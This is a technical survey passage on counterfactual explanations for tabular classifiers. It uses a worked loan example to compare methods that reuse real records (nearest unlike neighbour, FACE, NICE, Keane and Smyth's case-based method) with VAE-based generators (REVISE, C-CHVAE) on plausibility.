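# Plausible counterfactual explanations for tabular data from real records and from generative models

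## Counterfactual explanations and the claim about realism

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to an automated decision system would have to differ for the system to decide otherwise. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells them that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), probably the best-known proposal of the idea. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or work out what to change before applying again, without needing to know anything about the system's inner workings.

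The decision system in these cases is a classifier, a function that takes a description of a case and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". The description usually comes from tabular data, in which each row is a record (a person, a patient, a house) and each column is a feature. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) points out that such tables mix whole numbers such as heart rate, continuous measurements such as body mass index, and unordered categories such as blood type. Software commonly turns a categorical feature into 0-or-1 columns, one for each possible value, and a record then makes sense only if exactly one of those columns holds a 1.

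A counterfactual is an altered version of the input record that the classifier places in the other class. An explanation method can look up a suitable row in existing data, assemble one from pieces of existing rows, or compute a new one. Many researchers hold that reusing real data gives more realistic explanations. Whether they are right depends largely on what "realistic" means and which methods count as reusing real data.

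### A small loan example

A bank stores four features for each applicant: age, years employed, income in thousands, and housing. Its classifier approves a loan when the score, income/10 + years employed/2, is at least 10. The applicant (24, 2, 30, rent) scores 3 + 1 = 4, so the classifier refuses the loan. The bank's data contain two earlier records. Record A, (45, 24, 52, own), scores 5.2 + 12 = 17.2 and is approved. Record B, (23, 1, 28, rent), scores 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.3 and is refused.

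Nobody in the population starts work before 16, so years employed cannot exceed age minus 16, which is eight years for this applicant. The classifier does not contain this rule and will score a record that breaks it.

The applicant is six points short. Raising income alone to 90 or years employed alone to 14 could close the gap, as could an income of 60 with eight years employed.

### The optimisation of Wachter and colleagues

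Wachter and colleagues treated the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, write it in a general form:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; \ell(h(x'), y') + C \cdot d(x, x')$$

Here x is the original record, x′ the altered one, h the classifier and y′ the desired outcome. The classification loss ℓ is large when the classifier's output for x′ is far from y′, and d measures the distance from x to x′. The constant C sets the weight of distance relative to the loss. If C is too large, the x′ that minimizes the objective stays near x and leaves the decision unchanged.

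The 2017 version puts the weight on the prediction term instead, minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f gives a numerical score. It raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. Dividing by λ gives the same trade-off with C = 1/λ. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

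For the distance they recommended

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of a column's values from that column's own median. A change of five units therefore costs little in a column whose values vary widely and a lot in one where they hardly vary. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features untouched, which makes the result easier to read.

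In the loan example, suppose the MAD is 5 for years employed and 15 for income. Closing the six-point gap through income takes 60 thousand more, a distance of 60/15 = 4. Closing it through years employed takes 12 more years, a distance of 12/5 = 2.4. Any mixture of the two gives a distance in between, so as λ grows the search converges on (24, 14, 30, rent), a 24-year-old who started work at the age of ten.

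The objective does not rule out unrealistic combinations of age and years employed, because no term compares the two. The loss depends only on the score. The distance depends on the size of each change, measured one column at a time, and the data affect it only through the MADs.

Wachter and colleagues reported similar failures in their own experiments. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student the average prediction. The dataset coded race as 0 or 1, but with a plain squared distance, the search returned race values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned impossible grade-point averages instead. One student's went from 3.7 to −1.6, and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Scaling each feature by its spread brought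 the grade-point averages back into a normal range, and with the MAD-weighted distance they did not change. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, the team also limited every variable to the range seen in the training data.

These repairs work column by column, so they do not help with the ten-year-old employee, because fourteen years is well inside the observed range of 1 to 24. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that treating features as independent was naive, but argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and that counterfactuals can be useful without them, for instance to someone checking a file for wrong entries. Yet in discussing altered images that fool classifiers, they also warned that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a solution as being close to the starting point.

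### The properties of a good counterfactual

Later work turned such concerns into a list of separate properties. The basic one is validity, which means that the altered record changes the classifier's decision.

Proximity is how close the altered record is to the original, and sparsity is how few features differ. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, measure proximity by the sum of the absolute changes and sparsity by the number of features changed. A record with one very large change is sparse but not close to the original. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual good only if it changes one or two features. They based this limit on psychological findings about how people learn categories, and acknowledged that research on explanations had not yet tested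 it.

Coverage is the share of inputs for which a method returns a valid counterfactual. Some researchers count only counterfactuals that are also sparse, which lowers the figure. Diversity is how much several counterfactuals for the same input differ. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, gives the example of an applicant who learns that an income of 14,800, 15,000 or 15,100 dollars would have secured the loan. Those three answers are less useful than one about income, one about owning a car and one about paying off other debts.

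Plausibility is how closely the altered record resembles one that could occur in the population the data describe. It is easy to confuse with actionability, which is whether this particular person could make the change. Karimi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa. The record of a similar student who was born elsewhere and got a visa is plausible, but the refused student cannot change their birthplace. Guidotti notes that the literature uses "feasibility" for both properties, which adds to the confusion.

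Four candidate counterfactuals for the loan applicant show how the properties trade off.

| Altered record | Score | Features changed | Row in the data? | Obeys the employment rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A: (45, 24, 52, own) | 17.2 | 4 | yes | yes |
| (24, 14, 30, rent) | 10 | 1 | no | no |
| (24, 2, 90, rent) | 10 | 1 | no | yes |
| (24, 8, 60, rent) | 10 | 2 | no | yes |

All four counterfactuals are valid. The only real record among them is the furthest from the applicant and differs in every feature. The table doesn't show how common each record is, because two stored rows are far too few to tell whether a 24-year-old renter earning 90 thousand is rare in this population.

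### Three meanings of "plausible"

Researchers use "plausible" in at least three senses, to mean that a record exists, is typical, or is possible. These senses roughly follow a division that Karimi and colleagues found in the literature. Some methods pick records that are in the dataset or close to a prototype, others look for likely regions of the data, and others only keep each feature within its admissible values.

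A record exists, in this sense, if it is a row in the data. Of the four candidates, only record A passes this test. The test is strict because it rejects every new record, however ordinary.

A record is typical if many real records resemble it, which means it lies in a dense region of the feature space. Wielopolski and colleagues estimate this density for the desired class and require a counterfactual to reach a density threshold derived from the median of the training data. About half of the real records fall below that threshold, so this criterion counts them as implausible even though they exist.

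A record is possible if it breaks no rule about how the world works. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) takes this approach, letting the user set constraints on the new values, such as a ceiling on income, and on how those values may differ from the old ones. The employment rule in the loan example is a constraint of the same general kind, except that it links two columns. Possibility is a weak requirement, since an income of 90 at the age of 24 meets it even if almost nobody in the population has that income at that age.

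None of the three implies another without a further assumption. A row with a typing error exists in the data but may describe an impossible person. Under a smooth density estimate, a 24-year-old with nine years of work may count as fairly typical because permitted records lie close by, even though the rule allows only eight years. A method can also keep to an allowed region and still produce an atypical counterfactual. *PAR* (2026), which introduces a method for recourse (advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision), makes this objection to an earlier method that only requires counterfactuals to lie within the outer boundary of a set of data points, which can enclose sparsely populated areas.

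Many definitions combine different senses of plausibility. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines a plausible counterfactual as one that has feature values within the observed ranges and is not an outlier, which combines a weak test of possibility with a test of typicality. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) mentions many other formulations, including a causal one. So two studies with different conclusions about which method produces more plausible counterfactuals may have measured different things.

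### Native, endogenous and exogenous counterfactuals

*A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) introduced most of the terms for where a counterfactual comes from. A native counterfactual is a complete existing record, used unchanged. The obvious candidate is the nearest unlike neighbour, the record closest to the input among those of a different class. In the bank's data, which has only two rows, that is record A.

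Good native counterfactuals are rare because the nearest record of the other class often differs in many features, so most methods build synthetic ones. Smyth and Keane divide these by the source of their values. Endogenous counterfactuals use only feature values that occur in existing records, though perhaps in a new combination. Exogenous counterfactuals may also use values that the method interpolates or makes up. Smyth and Keane give the example of an explanation that a house would need 2.32 bedrooms to fetch a higher price, which is impossible.

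Guidotti defines "endogenous" slightly more broadly, so that it also covers methods that copy whole rows. In this wider sense, an endogenous method takes all its feature values from existing records, whether it copies one row or recombines several. Exogenous methods then include the optimisation of Wachter and colleagues and most uses of generative models. These models, of which the variational autoencoder is a common type, learn the distribution of the data and can produce new records from it.

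The bedroom example shows a real but limited advantage of endogenous methods. Copying values from a table rules out fractional bedrooms and a race of 0.3, but it constrains only individual values, as did the repairs in the law school experiment. The ten-year-old employee is a different kind of error, because each value is ordinary but the combination is impossible.

### The claim in a weak and a strong form

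The weak form of the claim is that whole real rows are realistic. Keane and Smyth argued that counterfactuals taken from the data are "real experiences" and so are inherently plausible, and a year later they called native counterfactuals "plausible by definition". *ElliCE* (2026) still makes this argument. It presents a recourse method that is meant to hold up across different models and can restrict its answers to real data points. It calls these points plausible because they lie by construction on the data manifold (the region of feature space where real records are found).

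If "plausible" means that the record exists, the weak form of the claim is true and needs no experiment. If it means possible, the claim holds as long as the data contain no errors. If it means typical, the claim is less certain, because every dataset has outliers and the nearest unlike neighbour may be one of them.

The strong form of the claim is that any method built on real values gives more realistic counterfactuals than any generative model. Few researchers say this outright, but it is a natural reading of Guidotti's survey, which states that only endogenous methods, the ones built on real values, guarantee plausibility. Even if the survey is right, the strong claim does not follow, because a generative method with no guarantee could still produce realistic records nearly every time.

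The strong form also extends the argument from whole rows to recombined ones, where the appeal to real experience no longer applies directly because no real person has had that combination of values. Smyth and Keane did not test whether the argument holds for recombined rows when they evaluated their own endogenous method. They considered the usual out-of-distribution checks irrelevant to this kind of technique and used closeness to the input as a proxy for plausibility.

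The strong form also cannot rely on the sense of "plausible" that makes the weak form secure, because a recombined record, like a generated one, is normally missing from the table. Any advantage recombination has over generation must be that its records are more often typical or more often possible, and neither follows from each value being real on its own.

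## What methods that reuse real records guarantee

Some methods that reuse real data return a stored row unchanged, while others copy only one or two of its values into the input record. The less of the row a method keeps, the less the use of real data guarantees a realistic result.

### The nearest unlike neighbour

The simplest method returns the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged. It runs the classifier on every stored record, discards those that get the same decision as the input, and returns the closest of the rest. Google researchers built this search into the What-If Tool, an interactive program for examining a classifier using only its inputs and outputs. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) explain in *The What-If Tool* that practitioners usually want to compare a refused loan applicant with the most similar person who got the loan.

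Which record counts as most similar depends on how the tool measures distance. For a numerical column, it divides the difference between two records by the column's standard deviation. For a categorical column, a match adds 0 to the distance, and a mismatch adds the probability that two records drawn at random from the data share a value in that column. If 80% of people own their home and 20% rent, a mismatch in housing adds 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a mismatch among ten equally common occupations adds only 0.1, so the nearest record may belong to someone with a completely different job.

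Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, proposed an algorithm (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) whose basic version works in almost the same way. Its distance is

$$d(a,b)=\sum_F d_F(a,b), \qquad d_F(a,b)=\begin{cases} |a_F-b_F|/\mathrm{range}(F) & \text{if } F \text{ is numerical}\\ 0 & \text{if } F \text{ is categorical and } a_F=b_F\\ 1 & \text{if } F \text{ is categorical and } a_F\neq b_F\end{cases}$$

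where F runs over the features and range(F) is the gap between the largest and smallest values in the column. In the bank's two-row table, the ranges are 22 for age, 23 for years employed and 24 for income. The record most like the applicant (24, 2, 30, rent) is B, at a distance of 0.17, but the classifier refuses B as well. The nearest unlike neighbour is A, at 21/22 + 22/23 + 22/24 + 1 = 3.83, when the largest possible distance within the table is 4.

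NICE also considers only records that the classifier classifies correctly. Brughmans and colleagues reason that the classifier's decisions are better justified around such records. They also think such a record is more likely to remain a counterfactual if the bank trains a different classifier on the same data.

A real record chosen by its recorded outcome may not be a valid counterfactual, because the classifier may misjudge it and give it the same decision as the input. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) selects the nearest training record whose label differs from the prediction for the input, and states that the result is always realistic. If "label" means the recorded outcome, the result may still be invalid for this reason.

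If the search selects records by the classifier's decisions, the record it returns is guaranteed to be both valid and real. But the search does not check whether that record is typical.

Wexler and colleagues show how a real neighbour can reveal unexpected behaviour in a model. A neural network trained on US census data predicted an income below $50,000 for a person with a capital gain of $3,411. The nearest unlike neighbour was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. One would expect a smaller gain to go with a lower income, and raising the person's gain to $20,000 also changed the prediction. Small gains made the network more likely to predict a low income, but a gain of zero, which 90% of the people in the data had, did not.

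### Errors, outliers and records out of reach

Stored tables contain mistakes. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists types such as outliers, missing values, duplicates and constraint violations, including temporal ones.

A nearest-neighbour search can favour a record that contains an error. Suppose an earlier applicant had the same details as the current one, but a clerk typed an extra zero in the income and stored (24, 2, 300, rent). The classifier gives this row a score of 31 and approves it. The row differs from the applicant in one feature. Because the false income widens the range of that column, the row lies at a distance of 0.99 from the applicant and record A at 2.99. The What-If Tool's rule would admit the row as a candidate. NICE would keep it if the recorded outcome was an approval, but drop it if the bank had correctly recorded a refusal, because the classifier's approval would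 then count as a mistake.

*Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) reports that its source data contained errors from manual entry and past database migrations, along with a few extreme but real values. The researchers listed constraints that every record had to satisfy and applied them to both the raw data and the synthetic records from their generative model.

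A correct record may still be an outlier. Suppose the bank's table also contained (25, 3, 90, rent), a real person whom the classifier approves with a score of 10.5. This record would replace A as the nearest unlike neighbour, at a distance of 1.06. If hardly any 25-year-old renters earn 90 thousand, the counterfactual is possible but not typical. It is also little help to an applicant who earns 30 thousand and cannot triple that, even though someone else reached this position, perhaps from a different starting point.

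### FACE and the path to a real record

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) proposed FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) to address the problem of records that are out of a person's reach. They argued that a feasible path, a series of small changes through well-populated parts of the data, should connect the person's present situation to the counterfactual. In their example, low-skilled mortgage applicants are told to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills.

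The algorithm treats every stored record as a point in a graph and joins two points if they are close enough, for instance within a distance ε. In one version, the cost of stepping from record i to record j is

$$w_{ij} = f\!\left(\hat{p}\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\right)\cdot \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

where p̂ is an estimate of how densely real records fill the space around the midpoint, and f is a function that grows as the density falls. Poyiadzi and colleagues used the negative logarithm in their experiments. With that choice, a step across a gap with density 0.01 costs between six and seven times as much as an equally long step through a region with density 0.5.

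The user then sets two thresholds for the destination, one for the classifier's confidence and one for density. The user can also rule out impossible steps, such as getting younger, and steps this person would refuse, such as getting divorced. Finally, Dijkstra's algorithm searches for the shortest path from the input to any record that meets both thresholds.

If the bank's table also contains the records (27, 5, 36, rent), (31, 9, 45, rent) and (34, 12, 48, rent), the classifier refuses the first two, with scores of 6.1 and 9, and approves the third, with 10.8. The 25-year-old on 90 thousand is still the nearest unlike neighbour by NICE's distance, at 1.06 compared with 1.18 for the 34-year-old. But if no step between records can be longer than 0.6, no chain of records connects the applicant to the 25-year-old, while three steps of 0.36, 0.50 and 0.32 lead to the 34-year-old. FACE returns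 the 34-year-old's record if it meets the two thresholds. Age and years employed rise together along this route, so it could be one person's career, though the applicant would need ten years to follow it.

FACE therefore guarantees more than the plain nearest-neighbour search. Its answer is a real record that is also typical, to the extent that the density estimate can be trusted. However, FACE may find no counterfactual. On an artificial dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues found none with strict settings (two neighbours per point and steps of at most 0.25), a good one with four neighbours and steps of at most 0.35, and a bad one with ten neighbours and steps of at most 0.80. Because FACE checks density only at the midpoint of a step, a long step can cross an empty region. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) introduces a later variant that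 checks density at several points along each step, which makes longer steps safer.

The reply to the problem of reach is only partly convincing, because each point on the path is usually a different person, and the existence of similar people doesn't prove that one can become the next. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, calls the link between such a path and actionability a hypothesis. Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to find out how well FACE's suggestions match the changes people really make.

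The counterfactual can also be far from the starting record. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) reports that after a few steps through the graph, FACE no longer favors small changes. One participant in that study objected to a FACE counterfactual that combined a doctorate with a job in tech support. Because FACE returns stored rows, someone in the data presumably had that combination.

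### Reusing the difference between two records

Few records differ from the input in only one or two features, so Keane and Smyth reused the difference between two stored records. They call a pair of records an explanation case if the two belong to different classes and differ in at most two features, ignoring very small numerical differences. In one of their examples, from blood alcohol data, an 80-kilogram man who drank six units within an hour on an empty stomach is over the driving limit. A man with the same details who took an hour and a half is under it, so duration may be the feature to change for similar drinkers.

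For a new input, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. It finds the explanation case whose first record, x, is in the same class as the input and most similar to it. The second record in the pair is x′.
2. It copies the input and overwrites the one or two features in which x and x′ differ with the values from x′.
3. It runs the classifier on the result and returns it if the class has changed.
4. If the class has not changed, it keeps the same one or two features but tries values from other records in the class of x′, starting with those nearest to the input. It stops at the first success and fails if no record supplies values that work.

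On five datasets, the first three steps found a counterfactual with at most two changes for just over 40% of inputs, and adding the fourth step raised this share to just under 94%.

Keane and Smyth expected their counterfactuals to be more plausible than those from methods that alter values freely, because every value comes from a real case. They also suggested that the pairs may capture relationships between features, since the pairs show which features tend to change together when the class changes.

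The construction does give some assurance about combinations of values. The new record takes its values from x′ where x and x′ differ, and from the input everywhere else. It can therefore differ from x′ only where the input differs from x, apart from small differences that the algorithm ignores. If the input closely resembles x, the new record resembles the real record x′ at least as closely.

However, a record can resemble real ones and still be impossible. Suppose the bank has records of two 30-year-old renters who earn 35 thousand, one with 10 years of work and one with 14. The classifier refuses the first with a score of 8.5 and approves the second with 10.5. Another applicant is 29 but otherwise identical to the first renter. The algorithm changes this applicant's years of work to 14, which the classifier approves, but a 29-year-old can have worked for 13 years at most.

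The fourth step weakens the assurance because the values may come from a record that is unlike the input in other features. In the original loan example, the method cannot start because A and B differ in all four features and the table contains no explanation case.

Smyth and Keane later extended the method to use the k most similar explanation cases instead of one. For each case, the algorithm builds candidates from x′ and from the other records in its class, keeps those that the classifier places in that same class, and sorts them by closeness to the input. When there are more than two classes, this test is stricter than the earlier one, which accepted any change of class. Smyth and Keane argued that the stricter test makes candidates more plausible by keeping them nearer to the class whose records they use.

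Raising k produced counterfactuals for more inputs, and they were closer to those inputs. But each additional explanation case is less like the input than the last, so the resemblance to x′ weakens. The new record can move closer to the input, the measure Smyth and Keane used as their proxy for plausibility, while moving away from any real record in the other class.

### NICE and the greedy copying of values

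The other versions of NICE start from the nearest unlike neighbour and try to keep as little of it as possible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), which uses counterfactuals to detect inputs unlike the training data, describes NICE as an improvement on the plain neighbour search.

NICE first lists the features in which the input and the neighbour differ. In each round, it builds one hybrid for every feature left on the list by copying only that feature's value from the neighbour, and keeps the hybrid with the highest reward. If the classifier gives this hybrid a different decision from the input, NICE returns it. Otherwise, NICE removes the copied feature from the list and starts another round.

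This procedure always finds an answer because NICE never undoes a copy. If the two records differ in m features, the hybrid matches the neighbour after at most m rounds, and the classifier already places the neighbour in the other class. The guarantee requires that the data contain a correctly classified record with the desired prediction, as Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) note in *counterfactuals*, which describes a software package that includes NICE.

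The user chooses one of three rewards. The classifier's score f runs from −1 to 1, and the input's predicted class ŷ is coded as −1 or 1. The input is x₀, the best hybrid from the previous round is x₍ᵢ₋₁₎, and the new candidate is x.

$$R_{\text{sparsity}} = \hat{y}\,\bigl(f(x_{i-1})-f(x)\bigr)$$

$$R_{\text{proximity}} = \frac{\hat{y}\,\bigl(f(x_{i-1})-f(x)\bigr)}{d(x_0,x)-d(x_0,x_{i-1})}$$

$$R_{\text{plausibility}} = \hat{y}\,\bigl(f(x_{i-1})-f(x)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(AE(x_{i-1})-AE(x)\bigr)$$

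The sparsity reward is how far the copy moves the score towards the other class. If each copied feature moves the score a lot, few copies should be needed. The proximity reward divides this movement by the distance the copy adds. The plausibility reward multiplies the movement by the fall in AE, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it, and one trained on the bank's data should rebuild unusual records badly.

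In the loan example, with A as the neighbour, copying age or housing alone leaves the score at 4, because the classifier uses neither. Copying only income gives (24, 2, 52, rent), which scores 6.2 and fails. Copying only years employed gives (24, 24, 30, rent), which scores 15. The sparsity reward therefore selects years employed. The proximity reward selects it too, because it gains 11 points for a distance of 0.96, while copying income gains 2.2 points for a distance of 0.92. NICE stops after one round and returns a valid counterfactual with a single change, but it describes an impossible person, a 24-year-old who has been employed for 24 years.

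| Values copied from A | Resulting record | Score | Approved? | Obeys the employment rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | (24, 2, 52, rent) | 6.2 | no | yes |
| Years employed | (24, 24, 30, rent) | 15 | yes | no |
| Years employed and age | (45, 24, 30, rent) | 15 | yes | yes |
| All four | (45, 24, 52, own) | 17.2 | yes | yes |

The optimisation of Wachter and colleagues, which generates its own values, produced an applicant who had started work at the age of ten. Restricting the search to real values made the result worse here, because the only larger number of years employed in the data belonged to a 45-year-old. NICE could build 15 records by copying one or more values from A, and the classifier approves the eight that copy years employed. Four of those eight keep the applicant's original age, which makes them impossible.

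The plausibility reward might avoid this. If the autoencoder reconstructs (24, 24, 30, rent) badly, copying years employed has a negative reward, so the method can copy age first, which has a reward of zero. Copying years employed in the next round then gives (45, 24, 30, rent), which could describe a real person. Dandl and colleagues note that, in general, hybrids from later rounds are less sparse and further from the input but may be more plausible.

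But this depends on the autoencoder. The formula also wrongly gives a positive reward to a copy that both moves the score the wrong way and raises the reconstruction error, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that a hybrid can have a larger reconstruction error than both of the real records it comes from, and consider this the most likely case, but they still found the reward useful in their experiments.

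### Rules for combinations

Guidotti classes NICE and Keane and Smyth's method as endogenous, and endogenous methods as the ones that guarantee plausibility. But in the same survey, Guidotti describes a plausible counterfactual as one that follows the correlations observed among the features. The 24-year-old with 24 years of work does not follow them, although every value comes from a real record.

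Even a method that returns whole rows can run into this problem when it accounts for actionability. If a neighbour differs from the input in features nobody can change, Guidotti describes a simple repair that overwrites those features with the input's values. He notes that the method must then check validity again and may no longer count as endogenous. If the bank takes record A and restores the applicant's age, the result is (24, 24, 52, own). The classifier still approves this record, with a score of 17.2, but unlike record A, it describes a person who could not exist.

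An explicit rule would catch these cases. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* gives the example of a rule that if the counterfactual has a higher level of education than the input, its age must be at least four years higher. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) learns such dependencies from data or takes them from experts, and enforces them during the search. A recombining method that enforces such rules can guarantee that its output contains none of the impossible combinations they cover. That guarantee comes from the rules, so a generative method can also provide it by applying the same rules to its output, as the birth registry team did.

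## How variational autoencoders produce counterfactuals and where realism can be lost

A generative model might avoid impossible combinations of values without being given rules, because it learns from the data which values tend to occur together. Many generative methods for counterfactuals use a variational autoencoder (VAE), though newer ones also use normalising flows and diffusion models.

### Encoder, decoder and training objective

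NICE's plausibility reward uses an autoencoder only to measure how badly the network rebuilds a record. A VAE can also produce new records. Its encoder is a neural network that takes a record x and outputs a probability distribution over codes z, where a code is a short list of numbers. This distribution is usually Gaussian (bell-shaped), with a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The decoder is another network, which takes a code and outputs a distribution over records. The space of all codes is called the latent space.

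Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average, over the training records:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr]$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, p(x|z) is the decoder's, and p(z) is a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The expectation is large when the decoder assigns a high probability to x given codes drawn from q(z|x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far q(z|x) is from the prior, and is zero when they are the same. The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log p(x), the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the record.

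Good reconstruction alone would not make the model useful for generating records, because the encoder could give every record its own isolated code and the decoder would learn nothing about the codes in between. The divergence penalty spreads each record's codes over a region and pulls these regions toward zero. Neighbouring regions then overlap, so the decoder has to output similar records for nearby codes. To generate a new record, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

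In the bank's data, one number in the code might roughly track a person's stage of life, so that age, years employed and income all rise with it. Raising this number would then increase age along with years employed. A VAE could therefore avoid generating the employee who started work at ten, even if the employment rule was never built into it.

### REVISE and the gradient search

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, kept the objective of Wachter and colleagues but searched over codes instead of records. Their algorithm, REVISE, looks for

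$$\arg\min_{z}\; \ell\bigl(f(G(z)), 1\bigr) + \lambda\, c\bigl(x^*, G(z)\bigr)$$

where x* is the input, G the decoder, f the classifier, 1 the desired class and λ the weight of the distance c. The search works as follows.

1. The encoder turns the input into a starting code.
2. The decoder turns the current code into a record, and the classifier scores this record.
3. The algorithm changes the code slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.
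4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the classifier gives the desired decision. The decoded record is the counterfactual.

Every candidate comes from the decoder, so the search can find only records that the decoder can produce. Step 3 uses the classifier's gradient to find the direction, so the algorithm can't be used with classifiers that have no gradient, such as decision trees.

Because the decoder rewrites the whole record, REVISE tends to change many features. On a dataset of credit card clients, it changed a median of nine features, while a method designed for linear classifiers changed two. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the decision. A VAE rarely reconstructs a record perfectly, so the decoded starting point differs from the input before the search begins.

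### C-CHVAE and sampling around the input's code

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, proposed a search that needs no gradient and so works with any classifier. Their method, C-CHVAE, encodes the input, draws random codes from a thin shell around the input's code, decodes them and runs the classifier on the results. If none gets a different decision from the input, the method moves the shell outwards and tries again. Otherwise, it returns the record with a different decision whose code is closest to the input's.

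Distance between codes replaces distance between records, so nobody has to decide how many years of employment equal a change of occupation. The What-If Tool and NICE both need a formula for such comparisons.

C-CHVAE also handles features that a person cannot change. Its VAE learns the distribution of the changeable features given the fixed ones, and the decoder outputs only the changeable features. If the bank fixes the applicant's age at 24, a well-trained model should rarely propose more than eight years of work. In contrast, overwriting the age in a finished counterfactual turned record A into an impossible person.

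The decoder models each column according to its type. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a Poisson distribution for counts such as late payments, a log-normal distribution for positive amounts such as monthly income, and a probability for each possible value of a categorical column.

One test of C-CHVAE used 10,000 artificial points in three round clusters and a classifier that accepted any point whose second coordinate was above 6. Two methods without a generative model changed only that coordinate and moved the points of one cluster into an empty corner. C-CHVAE placed most of its counterfactuals in dense areas. On two credit datasets, its counterfactuals were less often outliers than those of its competitors but required larger changes.

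### Averages, gaps and other predicted failures

Several ways in which a VAE could lose realism follow from how it works, although the experiments on these methods have not isolated them.

The decoder may average between separate groups of records. If it uses a Gaussian with a fixed spread, maximising log p(x|z) amounts to minimising the squared difference between the output and the original record. Suppose that records with the same code have 2 or 24 years employed equally often. If the decoder outputs a, its expected squared error is

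$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-24)^2 = (a-13)^2 + 121$$

which is smallest at a = 13. The decoder outputs 13 years, although none of these records has that value.

If half of these records look like the applicant, (24, 2, 30, rent), and half like record A, (45, 24, 52, own), the decoder also averages the other numbers. It outputs an age of 34.5, an income of 41, and equal probabilities of renting and owning. The classifier approves this record with a score of 4.1 + 6.5 = 10.6, so the average is a valid counterfactual even though it lies in the gap between the two groups.

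The averaged person still satisfies the employment rule, since 13 is less than 34.5 − 16. If every record in a group satisfies a linear inequality, so does their average. Averaging therefore tends to produce records that are atypical but possible, unless a rule is conditional or requires whole numbers.

A decoder that draws its columns separately can give worse results. C-CHVAE's decoder treats the changeable columns as independent of each other given the code and the fixed features. If age is changeable and the decoder draws age and years employed separately for the mixed group above, a quarter of the draws will describe a 24-year-old with 24 years of work, the same impossible combination that NICE produced by copying a single value from record A. A more informative code would prevent this by separating the two groups.

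*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) addresses part of the averaging problem by representing each number in a table by its position relative to one of several peaks in its column. The model can then choose one peak instead of producing a value between two, but it must still learn which peaks in different columns go together.

The search may also reach a part of the latent space that no training record occupies, where the decoder has not been trained to produce sensible output. C-CHVAE guards against this by stopping the search when it leaves the range of the training codes. But this range is only a minimum and a maximum for each number in the code, so it can include large gaps that contain no training codes.

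A decoder that outputs the most probable category can also fail to reproduce rare ones. If only 5% of the records with a similar code belong to people who live in housing provided by their employer, the decoder will never output that category. An applicant with such housing may find it changed in the counterfactual only because the decoder could not reproduce it.

Small datasets should make these problems worse, because a large network can memorise a few hundred records without learning what plausible records between them look like.

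Finally, the search can lead to unusual records. REVISE stops as soon as the decision changes, and C-CHVAE returns the successful code closest to the input's, so both tend to end just across the decision boundary. If the classifier separates two distinct groups well, its boundary runs through the region between them, where records are sparse, and a counterfactual just beyond the boundary may resemble neither group.

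### Errors in published counterfactuals

Examples published by Joshi and colleagues show both broken rules and fractional values. One client's highest bill in the last six months was 2,240, and the most recent bill was 2,050. For a neural network classifier, REVISE lowered the highest bill to about 1,549 and raised the most recent one to about 2,060. Joshi and colleagues pointed out the contradiction, since the most recent bill cannot be larger than the highest.

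Another of their examples contains the same error and a similar one. Its most recent bill of 4,995 exceeds its highest bill of about 3,028, and its most recent payment of 6,210 exceeds its highest payment of 639. These errors are not specific to VAEs, since the method for linear classifiers raised the first client's most recent payment to 6,010 and left the highest payment at 110. The few printed examples show that a VAE can break a simple rule linking two columns, but not how often either method fails.

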